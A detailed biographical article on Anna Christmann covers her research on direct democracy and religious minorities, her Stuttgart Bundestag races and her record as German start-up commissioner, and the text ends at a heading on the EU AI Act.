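# Anna Christmann: political scientist, Greens member of the Bundestag and German start-up commissioner

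## Her career in outline, and her research on direct democracy to 2013

Anna Christmann (born in Hannover in 1983) is a German political scientist and a politician for Alliance 90/The Greens, which she joined in 2003. She studied in Heidelberg from 2002 to 2007, took a doctorate in Switzerland in 2011 and worked there as a researcher until 2013, when she moved to the science ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. She was a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From 2022 to 2025 she was also Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK) and the federal government's aerospace coordinator. She sat on the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, made up of members and outside experts, from 2018 to 2020, and on a United Nations advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024.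 Since leaving office she has advised start-ups and founded SAI Europe. Christmann gives the dates up to 2024 in her *Bewerbung* (2024), an application to stand for the Bundestag again; the rest come from Berlin Science Week's speaker profile, *Anna Christmann* (2026).

A candidate can enter the Bundestag by winning a constituency or by taking a seat from a party's state list, a ranked list of candidates in one federal state that the party uses to fill the seats its share of the vote earns. Many candidates try both. The Bundeswahlleiterin's (federal returning officer's) list of everyone elected, *Bundestag election 2025* (2025), shows that Sanae Abdi of the Social Democrats won constituency 92 with 24.9 per cent, while Knut Abraham of the Christian Democrats ran in constituency 65 but got in from second place on his party's list in Brandenburg. When Christmann applied to stand again in December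 2024, she sought both the constituency Stuttgart II and a promising place on the Greens' list for Baden-Württemberg.

Her two government titles are easy to confuse. As a commissioner of the BMWK, she handled that ministry's own work on start-ups and digital companies. As the federal government's aerospace coordinator, she had to bring the aerospace policies of several ministries into line. Rise of AI's *Dr. Anna Christmann*, a profile from her time in office, also lists the aerospace post under the federal government and the start-up post under the ministry. Neither post gave her a seat in the cabinet.

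### Studies, and a first book on left and right

Christmann studied political science with mathematics and economics at Heidelberg. Her CV lists her doctorate only as "in Switzerland"; the German National Library's record gives the University of Bern and the year 2011. From 2011 to 2013 she held a postdoctoral position at the Centre for Democracy of the University of Zurich.

Nearly everything she published in these years is about direct democracy. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2011), the parliament's research service, define it as a system in which citizens vote on issues or bills themselves, whereas in a representative democracy elected bodies decide. Switzerland has the most extensive practice of direct democracy. Its citizens can force a vote on a law that parliament has passed (a referendum), and they can make a proposal of their own, which goes to a binding vote once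 they have collected enough signatures (a popular initiative).

In Germany, calls for popular votes came mainly from parties of the left, although experience in Switzerland and elsewhere suggested that such votes tend to favour the conservative right. Christmann took up this oddity in her first book, the 121-page *In welche politische Richtung wirkt die direkte Demokratie* (2009) ("In which political direction does direct democracy work?"), for which she surveyed members of the Bundestag and of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament. The Swiss left was much more sceptical of direct democracy than the Swiss right, so the German pattern was peculiar to Germany. The survey measured what politicians expect from popular votes, and in her next project she examined whether those expectations are correct, and for whom.

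### Religious minorities in Swiss votes

At Bern, Christmann joined a four-person team led by the political scientist Adrian Vatter, with Christian Bolliger and Deniz Danaci. The team studied whether direct democracy protects religious minorities or exposes them to the majority. On 29 November 2009, in the middle of the project, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets.

The team's final report, Vatter, Bolliger and colleagues' *Direkte Demokratie und religiöse Minderheiten in der Schweiz* (2011), goes back to the nineteenth century. In January 1866 voters granted Jews freedom of settlement, with 53 per cent in favour, but refused non-Christians freedom of worship, with 49 per cent in favour. In 1893 the first federal popular initiative in Swiss history banned kosher slaughter, with 60.1 per cent of voters in favour and a clear parliamentary majority against. The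 team concluded that there would have been no national ban without the popular initiative, an instrument Switzerland had introduced only two years earlier.

For the recent period, the researchers looked at the cantons, the Swiss member states, which decide whether to recognise a religious community under public law. Recognition gives a community the right to tax its members. The researchers found 15 cantonal votes on the concerns of religious minorities since the early 1960s. Voters accepted every proposal that the public took to concern only Jewish or Christian communities and rejected every proposal to improve the position of Muslims. Zurich voted no in 1982 and again in 2003, when opponents campaigned with the slogan "Tax money for Koran schools?", and Bern voted no in 1990.

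In Fribourg, a proposal to open recognition to Muslims, Jews and Orthodox Christians also failed, but its critics objected to a new scheme for sharing money between parishes, not to recognition itself. The team put it in a footnote as a special case, which seems fair.

The comparison rests on only fifteen votes, and only some of those concerned Muslims. The Zurich proposal of 1982 also gave foreigners a vote in church affairs, which may be why some people opposed it. The yes vote was also higher when the parties were more united behind a proposal. Still, the contrast between the groups is hard to explain away, and it fits what the team saw in other votes. Across a wider range of minorities, voters confirmed parliament's decision in more than three quarters of cases. Popular votes left homosexuals, disabled people and linguistic minorities no worse off than parliamentary decisions did, but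 foreigners did worse in popular votes on extending their rights. When proposals sought to cut minority rights, voters protected the people affected about as well as parliaments did.

Christmann and her colleagues called this a direct effect, in which voters overturn a decision made by parliament. A second effect does not appear in the election results, because a parliament that expects to lose a popular vote may write a stricter law from the start, or no law at all. The parliaments of Basel-Landschaft in 1984 and Zurich in 2005 gave up on recognising Muslim communities because the majority feared defeat at the ballot box.

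Parliaments also got round the voters by putting liberal recognition rules into total revisions, in which a canton replaces its whole constitution in a single vote. With so many new provisions to discuss, the clause on religion received little attention during the campaign. According to Vatter and colleagues, seven of nine cantons introduced the possibility of recognising Muslims in this way, though to differing degrees. The fear of a referendum therefore held some reforms back and pushed others into a less visible procedure. It is not obvious that supporters of direct democracy should welcome the second outcome, since it depended on hardly anybody discussing the minority's rights.

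Christmann and Danaci's *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights* (2012) examines the two effects together. They found that all the direct effects in the Swiss votes on religious minorities were negative, and that these appeared when the votes concerned the rights of "out-groups", groups the majority regards as foreign, such as Muslims. The indirect effects went both ways. Parliaments passed stricter laws where they feared a vote and liberal ones where they could include them in a total revision.

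Christmann's clearest individual contribution to this research is the work on indirect effects in the cantons, on which she published an article alone in the *Swiss Political Science Review* in 2010. The team produced the results on the 15 votes, the historical chapters and the analysis of the minaret vote. Vatter and Danaci's *Majority tyranny due to popular votes* (2010), which she did not co-write, contains the general finding that the effect of popular votes depends on how well a minority has integrated and on whether the majority sees it as foreign.

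That article is cited under two titles. The project's final report and the references in Christmann and Danaci list it as "Damoklesschwert Volksabstimmung? Genese von Anerkennungsregeln für Religionsgemeinschaften in den Schweizer Kantonen" (roughly "Popular vote as a sword of Damocles? The origin of recognition rules for religious communities in the Swiss cantons"). Jung's *Neue Literatur*, a bibliography of new work on direct democracy, lists it as "Damoklesschwert Referendum? Die indirekte Wirkung ausgebauter Volksrechte auf die Rechte religiöser Minderheiten" ("Referendum as a sword of Damocles? The indirect effect of extended popular rights on the rights of religious minorities"). Both entries give the same volume, year and pages (16, 2010, 1–41), so they refer to one article. The first title appears only in texts that she or her team wrote and may be a working title they kept in their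 reference lists. The second is therefore more likely to be the printed title, but a reader looking for the article may need to search for both.

The Swiss results may not apply to other countries. Anna Krämling later analysed more than 500 referendums for a book on oppressed groups in Europe. Her main result, as reported in Budrich's *Interview with Anna Krämling on "Tyranny of the Majority?"*, was that such groups were often able to benefit from direct democracy. This is more hopeful than the findings from the Swiss cantons, but the two are compatible if, as the Bern team thought, much depends on which group the vote concerns.

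### The dissertation: who checks the voters?

Christmann's dissertation is about the safeguard a country can build in, rather than giving up on popular votes, if they sometimes go against the rights of minorities. The German academic publisher Nomos published it in 2012 as *Die Grenzen direkter Demokratie* ("The limits of direct democracy"), a book of 291 pages. She examined how the arrangement between direct democracy and the *Rechtsstaat* affects a political system and its policies. A *Rechtsstaat* is a state in which law, and above all fundamental rights, binds those who hold power, including a majority of the voters.

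Christmann began with theoretical work on two principles that every liberal democracy has to combine and that can conflict, the rule of the people and the protection of rights. Following the political scientist Manfred Schmidt, she described two ideal types of liberal democracy at opposite ends of a range. In a *rechtsstaatliche Demokratie* the people's will is strong and the courts are weak, while in a *demokratischer Rechtsstaat* strong courts limit what the people can decide. She argued that a system can become a "defective democracy" if one principle outweighs the other too heavily, and that direct democracy strengthens the popular will. Where the courts are already weak, it can therefore do damage that it would not do elsewhere.

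Christmann was most interested in popular initiatives. In a referendum, citizens vote on a government draft, while in an initiative the draft comes from outside the government. Initiatives therefore shift more power to voters and are the most likely to clash with fundamental rights. Christmann assumed this danger and did not set out to prove it.

She then compared Switzerland with California. Both use initiatives heavily, and they stand near opposite ends of her range. Christmann's *Direkte Demokratie im Spannungsfeld zwischen Völkerrecht und Volksrecht*, a talk from her Zurich years, has the figures for 1990 to 2010:

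| | California | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatives in total | 137 | 76 |
| Adopted | 46 (34%) | 7 (9%) |
| Problematic for fundamental rights | 14 (10%) | 10 (13%) |
| Problematic and adopted | 10 (71% of the 14) | 4 (40% of the 10) |

Swiss voters rarely adopt an initiative, yet four of the seven they did adopt were problematic for fundamental rights: lifelong detention of sexual offenders (2004), the end of time limits for prosecuting certain offences against children (2008), the minaret ban (2009) and the deportation of foreigners who commit crimes (2010). Only 3 of the 66 other initiatives passed, or under 5 per cent. In California, 71 per cent of the problematic initiatives passed, compared with 36 of the 123 others, or about 29 per cent. These rates depend heavily on which initiatives are classed as problematic, and a reader might dispute some of the choices, such as the Californian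 measure that enlarged a DNA database of convicted and arrested people. Christmann also found from Swiss surveys that voters seldom gave a legal reason for their choice.

The two places handle such initiatives quite differently. In Switzerland the Federal Chancellery makes a preliminary check of the organisers' text before they collect signatures. Then, before the vote, the government gives its opinion and parliament decides whether the initiative is valid. Parliament can stop an initiative only if it fails one of two formal requirements or violates peremptory international law, the few rules from which no state may depart. One of these rules bans sending refugees back to persecution. A 1996 asylum initiative disregarded it and was the only initiative on Christmann's Swiss list that never reached the voters. Constitutional initiatives need a majority of both the voters and the cantons, but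 Christmann judged that the cantonal requirement rarely stopped any of them and mainly gave extra weight to small rural cantons.

In California the courts check initiatives against higher law. Anyone affected can go to court, and the important rulings on rights usually come after the vote. Courts test every initiative against federal law, and also test those that are ordinary statutes against the state constitution. This leaves a gap, because once a rule is in the state constitution, judges have to look mostly to federal law for a reason to strike it down. For example, Californian voters defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman by statute in 2000, with 61 per cent of the vote, and wrote the same definition into the state constitution in 2008, with 52.2 per cent.

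To find out how the two procedures work in practice, Christmann interviewed members of both chambers of the Swiss parliament in the spring of 2010 and compared how the parties had voted on the validity of four initiatives. A member of the liberal FDP told her that there had been little discussion because people were terrified that an initiative's backers would gain politically if it were ruled invalid. A Christian Democrat did not want to give ammunition to the Swiss People's Party, the right-wing party behind several of these campaigns. Christmann concluded that decisions on validity in Switzerland are plainly political. In her dissertation she went further and argued that the country could do without this parliamentary check altogether, since it was not a legal examination anyway.

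For California, she read the reasoning in the judgments, interviewed judges and other experts, and compared rulings by judges appointed by Republicans with rulings by judges appointed by Democrats. She found that politics influenced the rulings but was not the main factor. The judges also considered that a law came from the voters and tried to work out what the voters had intended. According to an older American study she cited, opponents usually challenge two thirds of the adopted initiatives, and the courts declare a third wholly or partly invalid.

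The Swiss evidence seems stronger than the Californian. Politicians who admit that they let an initiative through out of fear are speaking against their own interest, whereas a judge who denies having followed party loyalty is saying what any judge would say. The Californian argument therefore relies heavily on comparing rulings and reading judgments. Two cases also cannot show that courts make the difference by themselves, since Switzerland and California differ in many other ways.

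Christmann concluded that judicial review gives California a reasonable balance between democracy and rights, and that Switzerland lacks such a balance. She advised limiting the courts' review of initiatives to basic rights, because otherwise politics would become a matter for lawyers. She answered the objection that voters would never accept such a check by pointing out that in 2009 over 70 per cent of the Swiss said they accepted a legal review of initiatives in principle.

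For Germany this was an argument in favour of more direct democracy. Christmann answered the usual German worry, that popular votes would harm minorities, by arguing that Germany already has the protection Switzerland lacks, a powerful Federal Constitutional Court. She therefore recommended a little more courage. Vatter and colleagues in Bern had pointed the Swiss to German states and municipalities, which examine initiatives strictly before any vote. An early check avoids having judges overturn what a majority has just decided, but it also keeps some questions from the voters entirely. Christmann's comparison leaves the choice between early checks and later court review fairly open.

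Wolfgang Hecker, who reviewed the book from the standpoint of constitutional law, thought it pioneering work and well above most writing on the subject, in both its theory and its empirical chapters. His one complaint, which did not change his verdict, was that Christmann had ignored the many publications of Hermann Heußner, who had also drawn on Switzerland and California. The complaint has some substance, since Jung lists a 2010 article by Heußner on whether the Swiss minaret ban is an argument against popular votes in Germany, which is very nearly Christmann's own question. Wagschal later counted the book, in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz und die Wirkung auf die Staatstätigkeit*, among the works that extended research on the effects of direct democracy beyond taxes and public spending to the treatment of minorities.

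In Zurich, Christmann was already planning her next study, on the indirect effects of direct democracy in the German states. In 2013 she went to work for one of the state governments.

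## From the Stuttgart science ministry to the Bundestag, 2013–2021

In 2013 Christmann moved to Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, to work in the state's Ministry of Science, Research and the Arts. German states run the universities, so their science ministries have considerable responsibility. The minister, Theresia Bauer, was also a Green and held the office from 2011 to 2022, according to her CV, *Theresia Bauer MdL*. Bauer had studied political science at Heidelberg, as Christmann later did, and had represented the city in the state parliament since 2001.

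Accounts of Christmann's job there differ. Her own CV gives one title for the whole period from 2013 to 2017, *Referentin*, a policy officer responsible for a particular subject. Rise of AI lists two jobs, manager of the minister's office and policy adviser on science. The second is another translation of *Referentin*. Some English-language accounts call her Bauer's chief of staff, which is probably a grander name for the office job. The head of a German minister's office, who is not the ministry's most senior official, typically manages the minister's diary and the papers that reach her, and passes her requests on to the departments.

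Christmann seems to have held two posts, which have been given three different titles. The title she uses herself is the most modest of the three. Neither her CV nor the Rise of AI profile gives the order of the posts or the date she moved between them. Officials in either post work in the minister's name, so the titles alone are not enough to credit Christmann with any particular policy of Bauer's ministry.

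### Two elections in Stuttgart II

Germans cast two votes in a Bundestag election, the first for a constituency candidate and the second for a party's state list.

In November 2016, the Greens of Baden-Württemberg met in Schwäbisch Gmünd to rank their candidates for the following year's Bundestag election. Christmann, who was standing in Stuttgart, was placed eleventh. According to the regional newspaper GEA (2016), Birgitt Bender, a health policy specialist from Stuttgart, had held the same place at an earlier election and missed out because only ten Greens got in. The party's state chairman, Oliver Hildenbrand, thought that as many as 15 might make it this time.

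She stood in the constituency Stuttgart II as well, both in 2017 and in 2021. The main parties' shares of the vote there, in per cent, were:

| | First votes 2017 | Second votes 2017 | First votes 2021 | Second votes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 18.5 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| Greens | 15.9 | 15.3 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| FDP (liberals) | 8.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 15.3 |
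| AfD (far right) | 10.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| The Left | 8.9 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

In 2017 Christmann came third. Karin Maag of the CDU won with 46,166 votes, ahead of the SPD with 25,469 and the Greens with 21,850, according to the final count (Landeswahlleiterin Baden-Württemberg, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Wahl zum Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017*, 2017). The city of Stuttgart's analysis of the election noted that it was Maag's third win in a row.

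The CDU won all 38 constituencies in Baden-Württemberg, so every Green member from the state entered the Bundestag through the party list. *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, 2017) breaks down the 13 seats the Greens won there with 13.5 per cent of the second votes. The first calculation gave the Greens eleven seats and the CDU 27. Because the CDU kept all 38 seats it had won, the other parties received extra seats to compensate under the rules of the time, and two of these went to the Greens in Baden-Württemberg.

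Christmann therefore had the last of the eleven seats that the Greens would have received without the extra seats. Danyal Bayaz and Margit Stumpp, in twelfth and thirteenth place, got in because of the extra seats. If the party had done slightly worse, Christmann would have needed one too.

The 2021 election was much closer. Maximilian Mörseburg, the CDU's new candidate, won Stuttgart II by 2,866 votes, with 34,312 to Christmann's 31,446.

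Most of Christmann's gain between 2017 and 2021 was probably due to her party. The Greens' share of first votes in the constituency rose by 7.8 percentage points, while their share of second votes rose by 6.0. In neighbouring Stuttgart I, their share of first votes rose by more, 10.2 points, and Cem Özdemir won the seat. Still, Christmann's share of first votes was 2.4 points higher than her party's share of second votes in 2021, compared with 0.6 points higher in 2017.

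Some of this may reflect personal support and some tactical voting. The SPD had the most second votes in Stuttgart II but came third in first votes, so some of its supporters must have backed another party's candidate. Mörseburg had an even larger lead over his party, with a first-vote share 4.5 points above the CDU's second-vote share.

Christmann lost the constituency but stayed in the Bundestag through the state list, on which she had moved up to eighth. The Greens won 18 seats in Baden-Württemberg, four in constituencies and 14 from the list. She was sixth of those 14, a far safer position than in 2017.

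### An opposition member for research and digital policy

In her first term the Greens were the smallest group in the Bundestag, with 67 of 709 members. The governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, had 399, so a Green motion could pass only with their support. Opposition members had to work mainly through committees, speeches and questions to the government.

Christmann sat on the committee for education and research from 2017 and was still a member in December 2024, according to her CV. Until 2021 she also belonged to the committee on the digital agenda and the subcommittee on civic engagement. She was the Greens' parliamentary spokesperson on innovation and technology policy. From 2019 she was also a German delegate to the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly. She was deputy chair of the German-Swiss parliamentary friendship group.

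She took up the question of who in the federal government was responsible for digital policy. Early in the term she asked in writing which ministry units dealt with digitalisation. The government must answer such questions from any member of the Bundestag.

In 2019 the FDP, another opposition party, asked the government to update the answer it had given Christmann and break it down by ministry. By then the government had a strategy called "Digitalisierung gestalten" ("Shaping digitalisation"). The government had said that joint workshops between ministries had worked well in drawing up the strategy, and that it wanted new ways of working across ministries rather than new structures. The FDP wanted to know what this meant in staff and money. It asked about 111 projects from the strategy, including broadband, the digitisation of films, the government's AI strategy and support for young companies.

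The Chancellery replied in April 2019 in *Ressourceneinsatz der Bundesregierung bei der Implementierung der Umsetzungsstrategie „Digitalisierung gestalten“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019). It said a complete list was impossible because nearly every unit in the federal administration worked on some aspect of digitalisation, so it listed only the units that took the lead on the subject. The staff figures were largely estimates and excluded anyone who spent a fifth of their time or less on digital matters.

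The FDP had also asked how many contact persons for digitalisation each ministry had. The Chancellery said that no such role existed and that anyone working on digitalisation could be contacted about it.

Spending was also hard to trace. The FDP asked what the ministries were paying for outside advice and support on these projects. Those that gave figures for 2018 had spent about €67 million in total, more than a third of it in the interior ministry's digital department. The defence ministry said it could not reasonably assign such costs to individual projects. The research ministry, whose work Christmann's main committee followed, often used outside agencies to manage its projects. It gave no total either and referred the FDP to the individual items in its budget.

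The government had a point, since digital technology affects almost everything a ministry does, and a list of every unit involved would be of little use. But the answer made it difficult for parliament to hold anyone to account. If a project ran late, a member could find out which unit was in charge of it, but could hardly find out how many people were working on it or what it cost. The traceable result of Christmann's question is that another party used the answer as the starting point for a much more detailed inquiry. The question did not change how the government divided up the work.

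### The study commission on artificial intelligence

Christmann had more opportunity to work with the governing parties through the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, which included members of all the party groups. The commission could recommend measures to parliament but could not pass laws or instruct the government.

The commission's full title was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". It ran from September 2018 to October 2020, according to *Lebenslauf Ronja Kemmer* (Kemmer, 2026), the CV of the CDU politician who led the CDU/CSU members on it. The commission was to examine AI's effects on society and the environment as well as its potential for the economy.

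The commission presented its results in Berlin on 28 September 2020. The last part of the programme included a panel on which the SPD, the AfD and the Greens each summed up. The caption to a photograph by Neumann (2020) identifies Christmann as the speaker for the Greens. Her group evidently trusted her to represent it on the subject, but she was one of many members who worked on the report, and her role on the panel does not show which recommendations came from her.

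Timing also limited what the commission could achieve. The FDP had already asked about the government's AI strategy, among other projects, in its 2019 inquiry, well over a year before the commission finished. The policy was therefore already under way, and the commission's members could hope to correct it more than to design it.

Christmann continued to connect AI with the environment. In her 2024 application to stand again, she wrote that combining AI with climate protection was crucial if Europe was to remain an important place for technology and industry. She wanted the Greens to use that potential while pressing for energy-efficient data centres, and to limit the danger AI-generated disinformation poses to democracy.

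## Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups, 2022–2025

In December 2021 the Greens formed a government with the SPD and the FDP, and Robert Habeck, also a Green, took over the BMWK. On 5 January 2022 the cabinet appointed Christmann aerospace coordinator. BMWK (2022) announced her appointment along with three others but did not mention the start-up post.

Two weeks later, the start-up news site Startbase relayed a report from the magazine *Capital* that Christmann would also become start-up commissioner (Deistler, 2022, *Bundestag*). Neither she nor the ministry had confirmed it, but it was plausible because her predecessor, Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU, had also held both posts. On 9 March she met the ministry's start-up advisers as commissioner (Lexa, 2022, *Fit für Start-ups*). She therefore probably took up the post between 19 January and 9 March 2022.

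### What the commissioner could decide

Christmann had very little staff. BMWK's *Organisationsplan* (2022), the ministry's organisation chart of 24 March 2022, shows one named assistant for her two posts and no unit reporting to her. One unit in the department for digital and innovation policy handled start-up policy along with telecommunications, media and the post. The head of that department, Daniela Brönstrup, reported to Udo Philipp, one of the state secretaries who run a German ministry under the minister. The units for start-up finance also reported to Philipp, while the unit that advised people on founding a company came under another state secretary, Sven Giegold.

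According to this chart, Christmann could not instruct the officials who drafted laws and ran funding programmes. She had no units of her own, so she presumably had no programme budget either. She had to persuade Habeck, Philipp and their staff. She could also vote on the resulting bills because she kept her seat in the Bundestag.

Her standing with other ministries was even weaker. As commissioner she spoke only for the BMWK, but much of what start-ups wanted was up to other ministries. The finance ministry, which the FDP led until November 2024, was responsible for tax law. The digital ministry submitted the federal government's overall plan for digital policy, the *Digitalstrategie* (2022), which made each ministry responsible for carrying out its own projects.

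Habeck also dealt with founders directly, so they did not have to go through the ministry's commissioner. On 1 August 2022 he appointed ten new members to the ministry's advisory board on the young digital economy (BMWK, 2022). In May 2024 he started a "Startup Circle", inviting up to five people from the start-up scene to each meeting (BMWK, 2024).

### The start-up strategy of July 2022

The coalition parties had promised a comprehensive start-up strategy, and the BMWK led the drafting. Companies, associations and others contributed through workshops and an online consultation, according to the Deutscher Städtetag (2022), the association of German cities. The ministry finished its draft on 3 June 2022 and then needed the other ministries' agreement, according to *Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2022) by BVK, the private equity investors' association. The cabinet adopted the strategy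 on 27 July. Habeck signed the Bundesregierung's letter (2022) sending it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments.

The strategy has 127 measures in ten fields of action, which BMWK (2022) listed on its adoption. The government's later count in BMWK's *Zweiter Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung der Start-up-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2024), the second progress report, gives these results for September 2024:

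| Field of action | Share carried out |
|---|---|
| Finance | 82% |
| Recruiting staff, employee share ownership | 90% |
| Easier and more digital founding | 64% |
| Women founders and diversity | 100% |
| Spin-offs from universities and research | 85% |
| Start-ups serving the common good | 60% |
| Public contracts | 67% |
| Access to data | 60% |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 40% |
| Networks, events and support abroad | 96% |
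| All fields | 81% |

The total was up from 45 per cent a year earlier. Another 17 per cent was in concrete preparation, and 2 per cent had not started.

The ministry assessed its own work here, and the method is generous. The ministry counts measures that are still running as carried out, and it counts "priority" measures double regardless of their size. A dialogue with founders about equality at work therefore counts as much as a €1 billion growth fund. The ministry did warn that the measures differ greatly in importance and effort, and that readers should read the percentages together with the descriptions.

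To fund start-ups, the government mostly built on the Zukunftsfonds ("future fund"), a €10 billion programme running to 2030 that the previous government had started. By the end of 2023 the programme had committed €1.9 billion and paid out €475 million. Its largest success was probably the Wachstumsfonds Deutschland, a fund that invests in other venture capital funds. It reached its target of €1 billion, about two thirds of it from private institutions such as pension funds and insurers. In June 2024 another fund, of €660 million, opened for companies in later rounds of growth.

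Employee share ownership needed a change in tax law. A start-up that cannot pay high salaries can offer its staff shares instead, but the tax office treats the shares as wages. An employee may then owe tax on shares that have not yet brought in any money, which people in the field call the "dry income" problem. The Zukunftsfinanzierungsgesetz (Future Financing Act) let more employees put off the tax:

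| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of the company | 12 years | 20 years |
| Maximum number of employees | under 250 | under 1,000 |
| Tax due at the latest after | 12 years | 15 years |
| Annual tax-free allowance | €1,440 | €2,000 |

If their employer accepts liability for the tax, employees can defer it even longer, until they sell the shares, and changing jobs no longer triggers it immediately.

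### Bitkom's criticisms and the government's answers

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, followed all this closely. Its members gain from lower taxes and more public money, so it has a stake in what it demands, but it also knew where they were losing staff and investors.

On the day of adoption, Bitkom (2022) called the strategy good news. It was less enthusiastic in its detailed assessment, *Startup-Strategie*, and asked for a concrete timetable and clear milestones. The German AI Association (2022), which represents AI companies, also complained that there was no timetable. The government responded with a general deadline of the end of the parliamentary term, subject to the budget, and annual progress reports that let outsiders see how far each measure had got, but only after the fact.

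Bitkom also argued that raising the tax allowance would not be decisive for employee shares and that the government had to solve the dry income problem. The government raised the allowance and also addressed dry income, so Bitkom largely got what it wanted on this point. A weakness of the solution is that an employee who leaves, or who still holds the shares after 15 years, depends on the employer's willingness to take on the tax risk. In 2026 the next government again put employee shares among its top measures.

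The association's third concern was that German start-ups relied on foreign money. Foreign investors took part in nine out of ten larger financing rounds, and 62 per cent of start-ups thought there was too little venture capital in Germany. The private money in the Wachstumsfonds was a direct response, as was a wider VAT exemption for managing venture capital funds, which Bitkom had asked for. Even so, the BMWK conceded in 2024 that Germany ranked only in the middle internationally for venture capital investment, at 0.18 per cent of economic output.

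In a 2022 Bitkom survey, 58 per cent of start-ups expected that most of the coalition's promises to them would not be fulfilled. By its own count, the government did better than they expected. It did worst on changes that needed new general laws. In September 2024, the reform of public procurement and the law on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out technologies that existing rules do not yet allow, were both still undecided. The coalition broke up two months later. The *Startup- und Scaleup-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2026), the successor strategy from the renamed economics ministry (BMWE), took up both subjects again.

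The strategy's effect on the number of start-ups is harder to judge. Founders set up 1,384 in the first half of 2024, 15 per cent more than in the previous half-year, and Habeck was convinced that the government's efforts were already working. In the first half of 2026 the number reached a record 3,053. But the number of new AI start-ups had already risen by 67 per cent in 2023, a weak year for new start-ups overall, so the technology probably explains part of the growth. Interest rates also mattered. In its first progress report, the government had blamed them for making investors more cautious.

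### Her own list of achievements

In December 2024, in her application to stand again, Christmann wrote that she had "viele konkrete Projekte vorangebracht" (moved many concrete projects forward). She listed the strategy, the funding of climate technology, the founding of the Data Institute, the competition for start-up centres at universities and, as part of her work for more diversity, the programme "Exist Women". In this careful wording, which is hard to disprove, she did not claim to have invented or decided anything.

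The start-up strategy is the achievement that can most safely be credited to Christmann. It was the first comprehensive one a German federal government had adopted, it fell within her brief, and the ministry wrote it while she was in office. However, the official papers credit the ministry and carry Habeck's name, and they do not distinguish her contribution from that of Philipp's officials.

Funding for climate technology did increase. The DeepTech & Climate Fonds, which started in February 2023, had invested about €43 million in ten high-tech start-ups by September 2024, though not all of them were climate companies. In February 2024 the government released another €1.75 billion up to 2030, including as much as €850 million for direct stakes in start-ups working on AI, climate, quantum or biotechnology. Most of this second sum was still only planned when she wrote. Philipp's units were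 in charge of it, and a subsidiary of the state development bank KfW was to make the investments.

The Data Institute is the weakest item. The government wanted it to help companies, researchers and public offices share and use data, and Christmann listed its "Gründung" (founding) in her application. Less than three months earlier, in September 2024, the BMWK had reported that the institute did not yet exist. Two trial projects were under way, one on the after-effects of COVID and one on energy, and the government was holding talks with bidders about the institute's tasks and organisation. It hoped to found a first, minimal version by the middle of 2025. Christmann could fairly say that she had helped prepare the institute, but a party member reading her application could easily have thought it was already open. The institute is not among the top measures of the 2026 strategy.

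The ministry started "Exist Women" in 2023 to raise the share of women who run and own innovative companies. It is part of Exist, the ministry's long-standing programme for start-ups from universities, and offers women students and graduates mentoring, coaching, a budget for expenses and in some cases a grant. The ministry counted over 1,000 participants in the pilot phase. The programme continued under the next government, and BMWE's brochure *Das ist EXIST* (2025) presents it as one of Exist's four funding lines. The number of participants shows interest in the programme, but it would take some years of company records to tell whether it worked.

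### The competition for start-up centres

As part of the strategy, the government planned a competition in 2022 for a few outstanding start-up centres where universities, companies and investors would work together on spin-offs. It later named the centres "Startup Factories".

From 2020 to 2024 the ministry spent about €150 million on Exist-Potentiale, a programme that spread money across 142 universities to build up their support for founders. It paid for 499 jobs, of which the universities made 287 permanent. The new competition would instead fund a handful of large regional alliances and require private partners to contribute at least as much as the state.

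The ministry opened the competition in 2023 and received 26 applications. An expert jury chose 15 alliances, representing more than 100 universities and research institutions. Habeck announced them in Berlin on 6 June 2024. A photograph published by THM, a technical university in one of the alliances, shows him and Christmann with representatives from central Hesse. From July, each alliance received up to €150,000 to work out a detailed plan. Five to ten at most were to advance to the main phase in June 2025.

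By then Germany had a new government, and the decision fell to Habeck's successor, Katherina Reiche of the CDU. On 10 July 2025 her ministry named ten winners, the most the rules allowed. Nemitz (2025), in *High-tech spin-offs "made in Germany*, gives the figures: up to €10 million of federal money for each centre, about €110 million of private capital, 126 universities and research institutions and 144 business partners. The winners were alliances in:

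- Berlin and Brandenburg
- Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Heidelberg and Ulm
- northern Bavaria
- Frankfurt, Darmstadt and Mainz
- Hamburg
- Göttingen, Hannover and Braunschweig
- Cologne, Aachen and Düsseldorf
- the Ruhr region
- Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate
- Saxony and Jena

Neither the central Hesse alliance in the photograph nor the one led by the University of Bremen was among them. The Bremen alliance appears in PtJ's *Prämierung Konzeptphase EXIST-Startup Factories*, the official list of the 15.

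The private money seems very unevenly spread. Hamburg's centre alone can draw on €40 million from local foundations and companies, according to the University of Hamburg's *Over €50 Million for Hamburg’s Innovative Deep Tech Start-Ups* (2025). If that sum is part of the €110 million, the other nine centres have about €70 million, or less than €8 million each on average. Since the state only matches private money, some may not be able to claim the full €10 million.

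Sources also differ on the number of centres. One EXIST post mentions nine locations, while the EXIST programme page and the ministry's own result both give ten.

Christmann can fairly claim some credit for this project, which began and passed its first selection while she was commissioner. The final selection and most of the spending came after her term. A government led by another party kept the competition and, in 2026, made the centres one of the top measures of its own strategy. It is too early to know whether the centres will produce more companies than the older, broader programme would have.

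### The EU AI Act

Christmann also represented the ministry on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Member state governments agreed on a common position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two sides then negotiated until December 2023.

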